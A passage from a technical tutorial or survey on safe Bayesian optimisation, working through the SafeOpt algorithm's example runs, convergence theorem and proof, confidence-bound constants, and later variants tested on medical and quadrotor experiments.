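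| 5 | 1.9 at 3 | 0.18 to 2.80 | 1.41 to 2.63 | 1.65 to 2.93 | 1.11 to 2.79 | −0.28 to 2.81 | 3, 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.1 at 4 | 0.18 to 2.78 | 1.42 to 2.63 | 1.65 to 2.93 | 1.23 to 2.58 | 0.31 to 1.99 | 3, 4 | 0 |

In round 2 the certified set doesn't change. A setting can certify its neighbours only if the lower end of its interval is at least 1, and setting 1's is only 0.85. Its upper end of 2.75 would be enough to certify every setting within two steps, so setting 1 is an expander and SafeOpt measures it again. The second reading is close to the first, but it narrows the interval, raising the lower end to 1.25, which certifies settings 0 and 2 in round 3. These two tie for the widest interval. The algorithm doesn't specify how to break ties, and in this example it tests setting 2 next.

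The reading of 2.6 at setting 2 suggests that the function rises to the right, so in round 4 the GP predicts a lower value at setting 0, and its newest interval there starts at 0.01. SafeOpt keeps the earlier lower end of 0.18 because it intersects each new interval with the previous ones. Setting 1 is no longer an expander, because the nearest uncertified setting is now 4, three steps away, and the upper end of 2.63 at setting 1 is too low to certify it.

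In round 5, SafeOpt certifies setting 4 as safe because the lower end of the interval at setting 3 is 1.11. The GP's own interval at setting 4 reaches down to −0.28, so a rule that certified settings from the GP alone would not have certified it.

The reading of 1.1 at setting 4 is well above the threshold, but it raises the lower end of that setting's interval only to 0.31, so the certified set stays at 0 to 4 in round 6. Setting 0 now has the widest interval, but it is too far from setting 5 to certify it. SafeOpt still tests setting 0 because its upper end, 2.78, is above the highest lower end so far, 1.65. The search has moved from expanding the certified set to looking for the best setting in it.

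In these six rounds, every certified setting is still a potential maximiser and so belongs to Mₜ. With more data, setting 4 drops out of Mₜ once the lower end at setting 2, where the true value is 2.5, rises above the upper end at setting 4. Setting 4 remains an expander, however, because its true value is 1.2, so a valid upper end never falls below the 1 needed to certify setting 5. To certify setting 5, the lower end at setting 4 has to come within 0.2 of the true value, which takes about 25 readings there if they average near 1.2. All these readings go towards certifying setting 5, whose true value is 0.3. The definition of Gₜ doesn't depend on whether the new settings could have high values, which exploration rules designed to need fewer experiments try to change.

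### When to stop and what to recommend

The stopping rule of Sui and colleagues is to end the search when

wₜ(x) ≤ ε for every x in Gₜ ∪ Mₜ.

They then recommend

x̂ₜ = the setting in Sₜ with the largest ℓₜ(x).

If the intervals contain the true values when the search stops, every setting in Mₜ has an upper end at most ε above its own lower end. It is therefore at most ε above the lower end of x̂ₜ, which is the highest lower end of any certified setting. Certified settings outside Mₜ have upper ends below the lower end of x̂ₜ, so no certified setting beats x̂ₜ by more than ε. Comparing x̂ₜ with the reachable optimum also requires showing that the certified set has grown far enough, which is the harder half of the convergence theorem.

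Recommending the setting whose interval has the highest lower end gives the user a value to count on, while recommending the highest reading would favour settings with one lucky measurement. After round 6 in the example, the recommendation would be setting 2, with an assured value of at least 1.65 and a true value of 2.5. The rule above would not stop the search yet, since the interval at setting 0 is still 2.6 wide. But a recommendation is available after every round, so a user who runs out of time or patience can still use it. In their own experiments, Sui and colleagues ran each method for a fixed 100 or 300 rounds.

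### Why Safe-UCB can stall

A simpler method, which Sui and colleagues call Safe-UCB, keeps the certificates but drops the expanders. It applies the GP-UCB rule within the certified set, so it always tests the certified setting where the GP's current interval has the highest upper end.

Safe-UCB is as safe as SafeOpt because both certify settings in the same way. Safe-UCB expands the certified set only as a side effect of looking for high values, so it fails to reach a better region when the settings leading there have lower values.

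For example, let five settings, 0 to 4, have the values 1.9, 1.2, 1.5, 2.4 and 3.3, with h = 0, L = 1 and seed {0}. Every setting is reachable. But setting 0 can certify only setting 1, even if its value is known exactly, and setting 1 needs a lower end of at least 1 to certify setting 2. Suppose that after a few rounds the intervals are 1.7 to 2.1 at setting 0 and 0.6 to 1.8 at setting 1. Safe-UCB tests setting 0 because it has the higher upper end. Further tests lower that upper end towards 1.9, but it can't drop below 1.9 as long as the intervals contain the true values, so Safe-UCB never chooses setting 1.

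A growing multiplier doesn't reliably solve the problem. It may widen the interval at setting 1 until Safe-UCB returns there. If the mean at setting 1 is about 1.2, Safe-UCB returns when βσ exceeds 0.7, the difference between the two true values, and leaves once βσ falls below that. But βσ must fall to 0.2 or less to certify setting 2. If the readings are noisy, an occasional visit doesn't narrow the interval that far, so the search stays at 1.9 even though 3.3 is within reach.

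SafeOpt would test setting 1 immediately, because its interval is 1.2 wide, against 0.4 at setting 0, and it is an expander, meaning that a measurement as high as its upper end of 1.8 could certify setting 2 as safe. Setting 1 remains an expander even after its upper end has fallen below the lower end at setting 0 and it can no longer be the best setting. Bottero and colleagues note that safe exploration has to cover areas that provide information about the safety of other settings, even if the optimum is unlikely to be there. The random sampling at the start of Amani and colleagues' method serves the same purpose.

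### The 2015 experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt, Safe-UCB and the unrestricted GP-UCB on one synthetic and two recorded data sets. The synthetic test used 100 random functions on a 50 by 50 grid, drawn from a GP with a squared exponential kernel. Each function had 100 seeds, chosen at random from the settings with values above the threshold. With 100 rounds per run, that makes a million simulated experiments for each of the two safe methods. Both were very unlikely to sample a value below the threshold, whereas GP-UCB sampled a number of them.

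This test measured progress by regret, not by coverage of the reachable set. SafeOpt had lower regret than Safe-UCB on average, which the paper attributes to runs where Safe-UCB neglected boundary points slightly above the threshold and got stuck at a local optimum. This is the paper's best evidence that Safe-UCB stalls even on functions that weren't designed to make it stall. But the GP model was correct by design, so the test shows how SafeOpt behaves when its assumptions are met.

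The second test used the MovieLens-100k data, in which 943 users rated some of 1,682 films from 1 to 5. In each experiment, the algorithm recommended a film to a user, and the recommendation was unsafe if that user's rating was below the average of all ratings. Sui and colleagues set aside some users for training and used their ratings to describe each film by 20 numbers. They then modelled a new user's rating as a weighted sum of these numbers, with unknown weights, which amounts to a GP with a linear kernel. The algorithms could recommend only films that the user had rated, and received the recorded rating as the result.

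For one user, SafeOpt started with "Return of the Jedi" as the seed, which the user had rated 5. It then recommended "The Empire Strikes Back", "Stargate", "Star Wars" and "Heavy Metal", all of which the user had rated above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation was "So I Married an Axe Murderer", which the user had rated below it.

Over 300 rounds, Sui and colleagues measured the share of the reachable set that each method sampled, both before its first violation and when violations did not end the run. They chart both measures but don't give percentages. GP-UCB broke the limit much sooner than SafeOpt and Safe-UCB. When allowed to continue, it almost always sampled the entire reachable set, which lowered its average rating. SafeOpt covered slightly more than Safe-UCB, and both very rarely made unsafe recommendations. All three methods found a top-rated film quickly, so these data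 are weak evidence about which is the better optimiser.

The third test used recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal cord injuries and is closer to the intended use. The data covered 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cord with 126 electrode configurations, each described by four numbers for the positions of the cathode and the anode. The aim was a strong muscle response, and responses below a threshold counted as unsafe because bad configurations hinder rehabilitation and are often painful. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set, while GP-UCB soon violated the threshold. Both safe methods had an average response well above that of GP-UCB. Their averages were almost the same, so the expander rule made little visible difference on these data.

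In the last two tests, the algorithms chose from records of films people had already watched or stimulation experimenters had already applied, so no user or animal experienced the algorithms' choices. The worst options were probably missing from these records, because people tend to watch films they expect to like and researchers don't apply stimulation they expect to be harmful. This limits what the low violation rates can show. The rat test was also easier because it allowed 300 rounds for 126 configurations and because Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to the stimulation data beforehand, which someone treating a new patient could not do. The results don't test the theoretical multiplier either. Fiedler and colleagues note that the 2015 paper doesn't report its exact settings, and they infer from its descriptions that it used a heuristic instead of the proven bound.

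The 2018 paper by Sui and colleagues includes a live medical trial, though with StageOpt. Over ten weeks, one tetraplegic patient went through 564 trials of spinal stimulation while attempting to grip. StageOpt chose among the patterns of a 32-channel electrode, using the same expansion rule as SafeOpt, and sampled no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, though nobody could check this. From about 400 trials onwards, its patterns did better than the best one the physicians had chosen.

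## What SafeOpt guarantees and how the proof works

The six rounds on the eleven-setting grid used a fixed multiplier of 2, which carries no guarantee. Sui and colleagues prove a guarantee for a larger multiplier that grows during the run. It covers both safety and the number of rounds the search needs.

### The theorem

Sui and colleagues write βₜ for the square of the multiplier, and the formulas below follow them, so each interval is μ ± √βₜ σ. Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper assumes a finite set D of settings and a function f with Lipschitz constant L and squared RKHS norm at most B. The noise has mean zero whatever came before and never exceeds a fixed size. The seed is not empty, and all its settings are safe. SafeOpt runs with

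βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ),

where γₜ is the information gain. Let t* be the smallest positive integer for which

t* / (β_{t*} γ_{t*}) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², with C₁ = 8 / log(1 + σ⁻²).

Here σ² is the noise variance in the GP model, and |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of settings that exact knowledge of f would allow the search to certify. Then, for any ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, both of these statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

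- f(xₜ) ≥ h for every t ≥ 1.
- f(x̂ₜ) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every t ≥ t*, where x̂ₜ is the recommended setting and f*_ε is the ε-reachable maximum.

The second statement gives no guarantee about the global optimum. The user also can't compute t* in advance, because |R̄₀(S₀)| depends on the true f. Replacing |R̄₀(S₀)| with |D| gives a larger value that the user can compute.

The 2015 paper only sketches the proof. Berkenkamp and colleagues later published a full proof that covers several safety functions at once. Their version has the same form, except that γ is computed over all readings, and each experiment yields one reading per function.

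### Why no test is unsafe

The only probabilistic step in the proof is the claim that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval Cₜ(x) contains f(x) at all settings and in all rounds. The rest of the proof assumes that this holds and uses only deterministic inequalities.

Safety follows round by round. The seed is safe by assumption. If SafeOpt certifies x′ in round t, some x in Sₜ₋₁ has ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. The true value f(x) is at least ℓₜ(x), and f can drop by at most L·d(x, x′) on the way to x′, so

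f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

A similar induction shows that the certified set always stays inside R̄₀(S₀). Suppose Sₜ₋₁ lies inside it. Any x′ that SafeOpt certifies from a point x in Sₜ₋₁ would also pass the test with the exact value f(x), because f(x) is at least as high as the lower end of its confidence interval. The reachability operator with ε = 0 therefore adds x′ too.

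### Why the search finishes

The proof splits the run into phases during which the certified set stays the same. Within a phase, the upper ends of the confidence intervals can only fall and the highest lower end can only rise, so no setting newly becomes an expander or a potential maximiser. SafeOpt always tests the setting with the widest interval among these candidates. Since the set of candidates can only shrink and their intervals can only narrow, the width at the tested setting never increases within a phase.

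Information gain shows how fast it must fall. A reading at xₜ reveals ½ log(1 + σ⁻²σ²ₜ₋₁(xₜ)) about f, which is a lot where the model is uncertain and little where it is not. By definition, these amounts add up to at most γₜ. If the prior variance is at most 1, then

σ²ₜ₋₁(xₜ) ≤ log(1 + σ⁻²σ²ₜ₋₁(xₜ)) / log(1 + σ⁻²).

The interval at xₜ is at most 2√βₜ σₜ₋₁(xₜ) wide, so squaring and adding over all rounds gives

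w₁(x₁)² + … + wₜ(xₜ)² ≤ C₁βₜγₜ.

If a phase lasts N rounds and the widest candidate interval at its end has width w, then N·w² ≤ C₁βₜγₜ. So once a phase has lasted C₁βₜγₜ/ε² rounds, every candidate has an interval at most ε wide. In the first round, the proof has to use the GP's own interval at the seed in place of the unbounded one.

Now the certified set either grows in the next round or already covers R̄_ε(S₀). Suppose it doesn't cover R̄_ε(S₀). Then the operator R_ε adds at least one setting x to Sₜ, because if it added none, applying it again would add none either, and Sₜ would already contain everything reachable. So some certified x′ satisfies f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h. The upper end of the interval at x′ is at least f(x′), so x′ is an expander and its interval is at most ε wide. The lower end is therefore at least f(x′) − ε, so SafeOpt certifies x.

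When the certified set stops growing, the potential maximisers' intervals are all at most ε wide. By the argument behind the stopping rule, the recommendation's value is therefore within ε of the best value in the certified set. That set contains R̄_ε(S₀), so its best value is at least f*_ε, and the recommendation's value is at least f*_ε − ε. This bound still holds in later rounds because the highest lower end of the intervals never falls.

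Each time the safe set grows, it gains at least one setting, and it always stays inside R̄₀(S₀), so there are at most |R̄₀(S₀)| phases. The bound in the theorem is |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 times the longest possible length of a phase.

The search is certain to cover R̄_ε(S₀), so that set can serve as a benchmark. But accurate readings can let the search certify settings beyond it, as with setting 5 in the eleven-setting example, and each such certificate starts another phase. A limit on the number of phases therefore has to use R̄₀(S₀). Sui and colleagues describe a variant that also certifies settings from the lower ends of the GP's own intervals. Those certificates can lead outside R̄₀(S₀), so the bound for that variant counts all of D.

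### How wide the intervals are

Take B = 1, γ = 5, t = 10 and δ = 0.01. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, so

βₜ = 2 + 300 · 5 · 6.91³ ≈ 494,400,

and the interval extends about 703 standard deviations on each side. A function with norm at most 1 and unit prior variance can never leave the range from −1 to 1. Before any data, the theorem's interval at a setting is therefore some 700 times wider than the range that its own assumptions already guarantee.

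*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) blames the bound's large numerical constants. Later results have much smaller ones. The Chowdhury–Gopalan multiplier from 2017, B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))), needs only the noise bound R and no factor of 300. Berkenkamp and colleagues cite the same result but use the more cautious constant 4 where this formula has √2. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a bound from the doctoral thesis of Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori,

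√βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where λ is the noise variance in the GP model and Kₜ the covariance matrix of the tested settings. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use the same form. The determinant measures the information in the readings actually taken, whereas γ assumes the most informative readings possible. The user can compute it directly, and its logarithm is never more than 2γₜ.

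The table uses the values above with R = λ = 1. Its last column gives the number of readings needed at one setting to shrink the interval there to ±1, if the multiplier did not change.

| Bound | Multiplier √β | Readings for ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, 2015 | 703 | 494,000 |
| Chowdhury–Gopalan with constant 4 | 14.0 | 196 |
| Chowdhury–Gopalan | 5.6 | 31 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori, most informative readings | 5.4 | 28 |
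| Abbasi-Yadkori, ten readings at one setting | 4.4 | 19 |

With the 2015 multiplier, the interval after half a million readings is only as narrow as the range the norm bound implied before any readings. The later multipliers are between 50 and 160 times smaller, mostly because of their constants. Using the determinant makes little difference when the readings are spread out, but more when they repeat. Even so, Fiedler and colleagues warn that both the 2015 bound and the Chowdhury–Gopalan bound tend to be so conservative that they prevent exploration altogether.

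### How many rounds the theorem needs

The bound t* is even looser. One example has eleven settings, six of them in R̄₀(S₀), with B = 1, unit prior variance, noise of magnitude at most 0.5, σ² = 0.25, δ = 0.01 and a coarse required accuracy of ε = 0.5. Here γₜ is at most 5.5 · ln(1 + t/2.75), which it reaches when the function values at different settings are independent under the prior. Using this maximum in the theorem's condition gives the first two rows below.

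| Method of counting | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Theorem 1 with its own βₜ | 57 trillion |
| Theorem 1 with the Abbasi-Yadkori multiplier | 1.9 million |
| Squared widths added once over the whole run | 190,000 |
| Readings counted separately at each setting | 1,600 |

The other two rows come from rearranging the proof. The inequality for the squared widths covers the whole run, but the proof spends the entire amount C₁βₜγₜ again in every phase. Added only once, it allows at most C₁βₜγₜ/ε² rounds in which the tested interval is wider than ε. Each remaining round is followed by a growth of the certified set or ends the search, and there can be at most |R̄₀(S₀)| of those. It is therefore enough that

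t ≥ C₁βₜγₜ/ε² + |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1,

with the size of the reachable set as an added term and no longer a factor.

The count in the last row does not use γ. After n readings at a setting, the posterior variance there is at most 1/(1 + 4n), whatever the other readings are. About 265 readings at each of the six settings narrow every interval to below 0.5, and SafeOpt measures a setting more often than that only when the certified set is about to grow or the search is over. So either |R̄₀(S₀)| or γₜ can bound the number of rounds, but the original theorem multiplies by both. Counting setting by setting gives a far better bound on a small grid but a very loose one on a fine grid, because it doesn't use the information that readings at one setting give about its neighbours.

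Published refinements follow both routes. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) bounds the number of readings needed at each point, including those from earlier phases, which the previous analysis left out. The guarantee then holds however the user prioritises the points. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) studies an agent that moves between states. The bound there is proportional to the number of states times the number of visits each one needs. The paper calls this a worst case because it assumes that every state needs its visits independently.

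*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) adds up the squared widths once and obtains n*/(βγ) ≤ C₁/ε². This bound has the same constant as Sui and colleagues' but doesn't include the number of settings. Its rule allows a test at any certified point whose interval is at least ε wide. On a continuous range, the certified set has an edge where the interval's lower end equals the threshold h. If every certified interval is narrower than ε, the upper end at the edge is below h + ε, so no route with a safety margin of ε leads any further. Expansion on a continuous range doesn't proceed in steps, so the proof has no steps to count. The bound applies to certificates from the GP itself, and the system must be controllable enough to approach the edge and return.

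### How the rate depends on the kernel

On a finite grid, γₜ eventually grows only logarithmically in t, so t/(βₜγₜ) grows without limit and t* exists for every kernel. The kernel matters more on a continuous range, or on a grid so fine that the search ends long before the growth of γₜ becomes logarithmic.

*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) gives the growth of γₜ for most common kernels as t^ω log t, with 0 ≤ ω < 1. The squared multiplier βₜ also contains γₜ, so βₜγₜ grows like γₜ², or about t^{2ω} ignoring logarithms. The ratio t/(βₜγₜ) therefore grows without limit only if ω < 1/2.

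For the Matérn family, ω depends on a smoothness parameter ν. Small values allow rough functions, and the squared exponential kernel is the limit as ν goes to infinity. A GP on a bounded range with d parameters is a sum of independent components, and for a Matérn kernel the prior variance of the m-th component falls like m^{−(2ν+d)/d}. With t readings, a component stands out from the noise only if t times its variance exceeds the noise level, which is true of roughly the first t^{d/(2ν+d)} components. The information they carry is proportional to their number, up to a logarithm, and the remaining components together add an amount of the same order. So

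ω = d/(2ν + d), which is below 1/2 exactly when ν > d/2.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used ν = 3/2 for the quadrotor. With that value, the condition holds for one or two parameters but fails for three or more. With ν = 5/2, it holds for up to four. The original analysis by Srinivas and colleagues had a larger exponent, d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1)). Under that analysis, two parameters would require ν > 3, which would exclude the quadrotor's kernel.

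Even when the condition holds, the search can require many evaluations. The bound t* grows like (1/ε²)^{(2ν+d)/(2ν−d)}, again ignoring logarithms. For two parameters and ν = 3/2, the exponent is 5, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about 1,000. For ν = 5/2 the factor is about 25, and for the squared exponential kernel it is close to 4, the usual increase in sample size needed to halve a statistical error.

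If the multiplier grows too fast, t* can also fail to be finite. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* extends the theorem to heavy-tailed noise, keeps the factor |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1, and states that the multiplier must grow no faster than √t. Even √t is too fast, because γₜ also grows. The paper's multiplier contains the square root of a sum of t squared noise bounds. Unless the noise fades, this root grows at least in proportion to √t, so for small enough ε no number of rounds satisfies the condition. The safety half of the theorem still holds because it doesn't involve t*.

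### What safety must cost

These are all upper limits, so some of the effort may be avoidable. But at least for a search that knows only the Lipschitz constant, some of it is necessary, as a simple example shows. Suppose k + 1 settings lie in a row, with neighbours at distance 1, L = 1 and h = 0, and every true value is 1 + m for some small m. The seed is at one end. An unrestricted search could try the far end immediately. A safe search must first rule out, at each setting along the way, the possibility that the value there is just under 1 and the value at the next setting is just under 0.

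The two possibilities differ by only about m, and only at that one setting among those tested so far. If the noise is normal with variance σ² and the search is to reach the far end with probability 1 − δ, telling them apart takes at least 2σ² ln(1/(2.4δ))/m² readings there on average, by a standard information-theoretic argument. For σ = 0.5, m = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 187 readings per setting, or 1,870 for k = 10. So under a Lipschitz assumption alone, the number of readings needed can grow in proportion to the number of settings. A bound on the RKHS norm may rule out such a sudden drop, in which case readings at one setting can also give information about its neighbours and the argument no longer applies.

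Published lower bounds concern related problems. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) studies the search for the best of several options, each with an adjustable level that is safe only up to an unknown limit. The lower bound has the usual term for showing that an option is inferior, plus a second term for finding its safety limit. Both terms remain even if the learner may try any safe level from the start. The second term therefore covers only the samples needed to learn the limit, and approaching it cautiously would take additional samples.

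*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) proves a lower bound for linear functions, which its algorithm doesn't quite match. The bound assumes the learner already knows the best option and whether each other option is easier to reject as unsafe or as inferior. In *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*, Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023) find an extra term caused by forced safe exploration. But this term is in the upper bound for their algorithm, so a better algorithm might avoid it.

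The closest result for GPs comes from Prajapat and colleagues, who study how many readings it takes to learn a system's dynamics safely. Their lower bound nearly matches the number their algorithm needs for the squared exponential kernel, but the gap is larger for Matérn kernels. They derive the bound from ordinary GP optimisation without safety limits, so it seems to measure how hard the function is to learn, not how many extra readings are needed to stay safe. Nobody appears to have proved a lower bound on those extra readings in SafeOpt's own setting, with a norm bound and a seed.

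## How different certification rules change the reachable set

The theorem of Sui and colleagues applies to a search that uses a Lipschitz constant to certify settings as safe. Most later methods certify settings differently, which changes both the settings a search can reach and what its convergence proof establishes.

### The GP's lower bound alone

Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant in their first quadrotor experiment because it is one more number to tune, and the kernel already limits how fast the function can plausibly change. In the form that Berkenkamp and colleagues later analysed, the certified set for one safety function is

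Sₜ = S₀ ∪ {x in D : μₜ₋₁(x) − βₜσₜ₋₁(x) ≥ h}.

If every interval contains the true value, a setting whose interval has its lower end at or above h is safe, because its true value must also be at least h. The formula includes the seed separately because the GP may not be able to certify it at first.

Expanders also need a new definition, since the old one used L to measure distances. For each certified setting x, the algorithm adds a hypothetical noiseless reading equal to the upper end of the interval at x, refits the GP and counts how many new settings would pass. If any would, x is an expander. In the one-reading example, where a trial at 0 certified everything up to 0.60, such a reading at 0.60 would extend the certified stretch to about 1.69, so 0.60 is an expander. Because refitting the GP for every certified setting is slow, the algorithm checks only settings whose intervals are wider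 than that of any potential maximiser, starting with the widest, and stops at the first expander.

Certifying settings with the GP alone loses the proof that the search covers a known set. With a Lipschitz constant, learning f(x′) to within ε is enough to certify every setting the operator assigns to x′, whatever the other data are. With the GP alone, the lower end of the confidence interval at a new setting depends on all the readings together, so an accurate value at x′ may not raise it above h. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove safety for this version and say that full exploration is difficult to prove.

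Sui and colleagues' own variant adds GP certificates to the Lipschitz ones, so it still covers R̄_ε(S₀). Its sample bound is worse, because a GP certificate outside R̄₀(S₀) can start another phase of learning. On the eleven-setting grid, the factor rises from |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 = 7 to |D| + 1 = 12 when the bound counts all of D. Counting only the ten truly safe settings would be enough, because valid intervals never certify an unsafe one. Bottero and colleagues use that smaller count in their theorems, but the user knows only |D| in advance.

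GP certificates can also skip over a gap, because they depend on correlation and not on distance. Suppose that each setting is the angle of a rotating part, and that its effect repeats every eight settings. A periodic kernel expresses this:

k(x, x′) = exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/8)).

With noise variance 0.25 and a multiplier of 2, a single reading of 2 at setting 1 puts the lower end of the interval at 0.71 for both setting 1 and setting 9, because the two have correlation 1. The lower end is −0.30 at settings 0, 2, 8 and 10, and −1.77 at setting 5. One trial has therefore certified settings 1 and 9 but nothing between them. The rule doesn't require a safe path between the two, but the certificate at setting 9 is only as reliable as the assumption that the effect repeats.

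Ordinary kernels rarely do this. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that typical ones can certify settings only near past observations. The squared exponential kernel in the six-round example has length scale 2 and prior standard deviation 1.5. If the values at settings 0 to 5 were known exactly, the standard deviation would still be 0.19 at setting 6, 0.65 at 7, 1.13 at 8 and 1.48 at 10. To certify setting 8 with a multiplier of 2, the GP would have to predict a value of at least 2.26 there, but the true value is only 1.3.

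On a continuous range, the kernel determines whether better data could ever let the GP certify safe settings beyond a gap. Functions in the squared exponential kernel's RKHS are analytic, so exact values on any interval determine the function everywhere. Given exact values from 0 to 5, the GP could in principle certify safe settings beyond any gap, although even a little noise makes this hopeless over long distances. The quadrotor's Matérn kernel (ν = 3/2) doesn't allow this even in principle. With length scale 2, exact values from 0 to 5 still leave 94% of the prior standard deviation at setting 8.

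### Several constraints, and the quadrotor experiments

When performance and safety are separate functions, a setting has to pass every safety test:

Sₜ = S₀ ∪ {x in D : ℓₜⁱ(x) ≥ 0 for every safety function gᵢ}.

Here ℓₜⁱ(x) is the lower end of the interval for gᵢ, shifted so that each threshold is zero. A certified setting can perform arbitrarily badly. For a given seed and Lipschitz constant, adding a constraint can only shrink the reachable set, since each setting must pass another test.

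The SafeOpt-MC algorithm has a more generous test for expanders. In the Lipschitz version, a setting counts as an expander if testing it might show that just one constraint holds at an uncertified setting. For example, a setting near a boundary set by obstacle distance can remain an expander because the motor limit would allow going further. Tests there are safe but can't enlarge the certified set.

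The 2021 paper's experiments show why separate constraints matter. After tuning the two-gain controller described earlier, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a nonlinear controller for the same aircraft. Its two parameters were a time constant, which sets how quickly the aircraft responds, and a damping ratio, starting at (0.9, 0.8). Each trial used the same manoeuvre as before and was scored by root-mean-square tracking error.

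In one version, tracking performance was the only safety criterion. The search certified time constants as low as 0.3, which make the aircraft manoeuvre very aggressively and amplify measurement noise. The team stopped the experiment after a serious crash. Better confidence intervals would not have prevented the crash, because the safety function measured the wrong thing. A controller can track well on average and still be close to losing control.

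The team then added a second constraint, that the aircraft's angular velocity must not exceed 0.5 radians per second. The manoeuvre is hard to fly below 0.4 radians per second, so the safety value was usually under 0.1, the model's noise standard deviation. With the team's prior standard deviation of 0.25 and a multiplier of 2, the GP needs five readings averaging 0.1 at one setting before it can certify that setting from those readings. With both constraints, the search stopped expanding before it broke either limit. It moved towards higher damping ratios, which allowed slightly smaller time constants and better tracking.

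In the next test, the aircraft followed a circle of radius 1 m at 1 m/s. The tracking error could be at most 0.2 m, and the limit on angular velocity was the same as before. With the initial parameters, the aircraft lagged behind its target and flew too small a circle. The tuned controller followed the circle much more closely, and every trial stayed within both limits.

The last experiment added flying speed to the kernel as a context, a variable that affects the result but the optimiser treats as given. The covariance between two trials was the product of a kernel for the controller parameters and a kernel for speed. This let the team certify parameters at speeds the aircraft had never flown. They always chose the highest speed at which some parameters were already certified, which safely raised the speed from 1 to 1.8 m/s. Above that speed, the aircraft would have violated the tracking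 constraint.

The length scale for speed was 0.25 m/s. With a Matérn kernel of the kind used for the controller parameters, two flights whose speeds differ by 0.8 m/s have a correlation of only 0.03. Data from 1 m/s therefore give almost no information about 1.8 m/s, and the search has to reach the higher speed through intermediate ones. The best parameters also changed, from small time constants at 1 m/s to larger ones at 1.8 m/s, so the slow-speed optimum would have been the wrong choice at the higher speed.

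If the environment sets the context, as with battery level or weather, a context may arise for which no setting is certified as safe. The theorem assumes this doesn't happen. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that if it does in practice, the algorithm should stop and ask an expert for help.

These experiments show that the method works on real hardware, but they provide little evidence of how often it fails. At the 95% confidence level, thirty independent flights without a violation would still be compatible with a violation rate of almost 10% per flight.

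### Choosing tests by what they reveal about safety elsewhere

Bottero and colleagues also certify settings from the GP, but they define a reachable set to match. Writing s for the safety function, with threshold zero, they call a GP well behaved if its intervals have contained the true s at every setting and after every reading. Their operator is

R_ε(S) = {x : every well-behaved GP with βσ ≤ ε throughout S certifies x}.

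The operator keeps only the settings that would be certified under every data set that could have produced such accurate knowledge of S. Applying it repeatedly from the seed gives the reachable set, which therefore depends on the kernel and the confidence multiplier but not on a Lipschitz constant. Unlike the Lipschitz operator, it is hard to compute even when the true function is known.

Their algorithm, ISE-BO, also drops the expander set. For an uncertain setting z, let p be the GP's probability that z is unsafe. The uncertainty about whether z is safe is the entropy

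H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which Bottero and colleagues approximate by

H(z) ≈ ln 2 · exp(−(μ(z)/σ(z))² / (π ln 2)).

H(z), the uncertainty about whether z is safe, reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the predicted value lies exactly on the threshold, and falls to 0.11 two standard deviations away. For each certified setting x, the algorithm calculates how much a reading there would be expected to reduce H(z) at each z, and uses the largest reduction as the first score. The approximation allows this reduction to be calculated in closed form. A second score measures how much the reading would reveal about the best value in the certified set. The algorithm tests the setting where the larger of the two scores is highest.

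SafeOpt and ISE-BO can choose differently when noise varies between settings. Suppose that two certified settings both have a posterior standard deviation of 1, but the noise variance is 0.25 at one and 4 at the other. Each has a correlation of 0.8 with a different uncertain setting, whose predicted value is on the threshold. SafeOpt's width rule ranks the two certified settings equally. ISE-BO tests the less noisy one, because the expected reduction in entropy is 0.20 there and 0.04 at the other.

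Bottero and colleagues tested this on functions of four and six parameters, with two equally good optima and one half of the domain noisier than the other. Over 30 runs, their method found better values in the same number of trials than methods that choose by interval width, which sampled both halves about equally and got stuck near the seed. All the methods searched along random lines to handle this many parameters.

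On more ordinary problems, ISE-BO performed about as well as SafeOpt, both on 50 random functions of two parameters with 100 trials each and on a simulated rotary pendulum. The tests on random functions again showed why a search must also try to expand the certified set. A method that looked only for the best value in that set did very poorly when performance and safety were independent functions. It did well when they were the same function, because the edge of the safe region was then often promising too.

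ISE-BO can run on a continuous range, but the proofs cover only finite ones. They guarantee that the certified set contains the reachable set after at most N_S·N_ε tests, where N_S is the number of truly safe settings. N_ε can be enormous because its formula contains an exponential in 1/ε. If the predicted values never exceed 1 in size and the multiplier is 2, the exponential alone grows about 10,000-fold when ε falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The criterion causes this, because once a setting is almost certainly safe, another reading there gives almost no information about its safety, even if its value is still quite uncertain. The proof can therefore guarantee only very slow progress.

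### A distance taken from the kernel

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* keeps the structure of the Lipschitz rule but takes the distance from the kernel. For kernels that give every setting the same prior variance, the paper defines

d_k(x, x′) = √(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x′))),

and certifies x from x′ if ℓₜ(x′) − ‖f‖ₖ · d_k(x, x′) ≥ h. The reachability operator changes in the same way:

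R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : some x′ in S has f(x′) − ε − ‖f‖ₖ · d_k(x, x′) ≥ h}.

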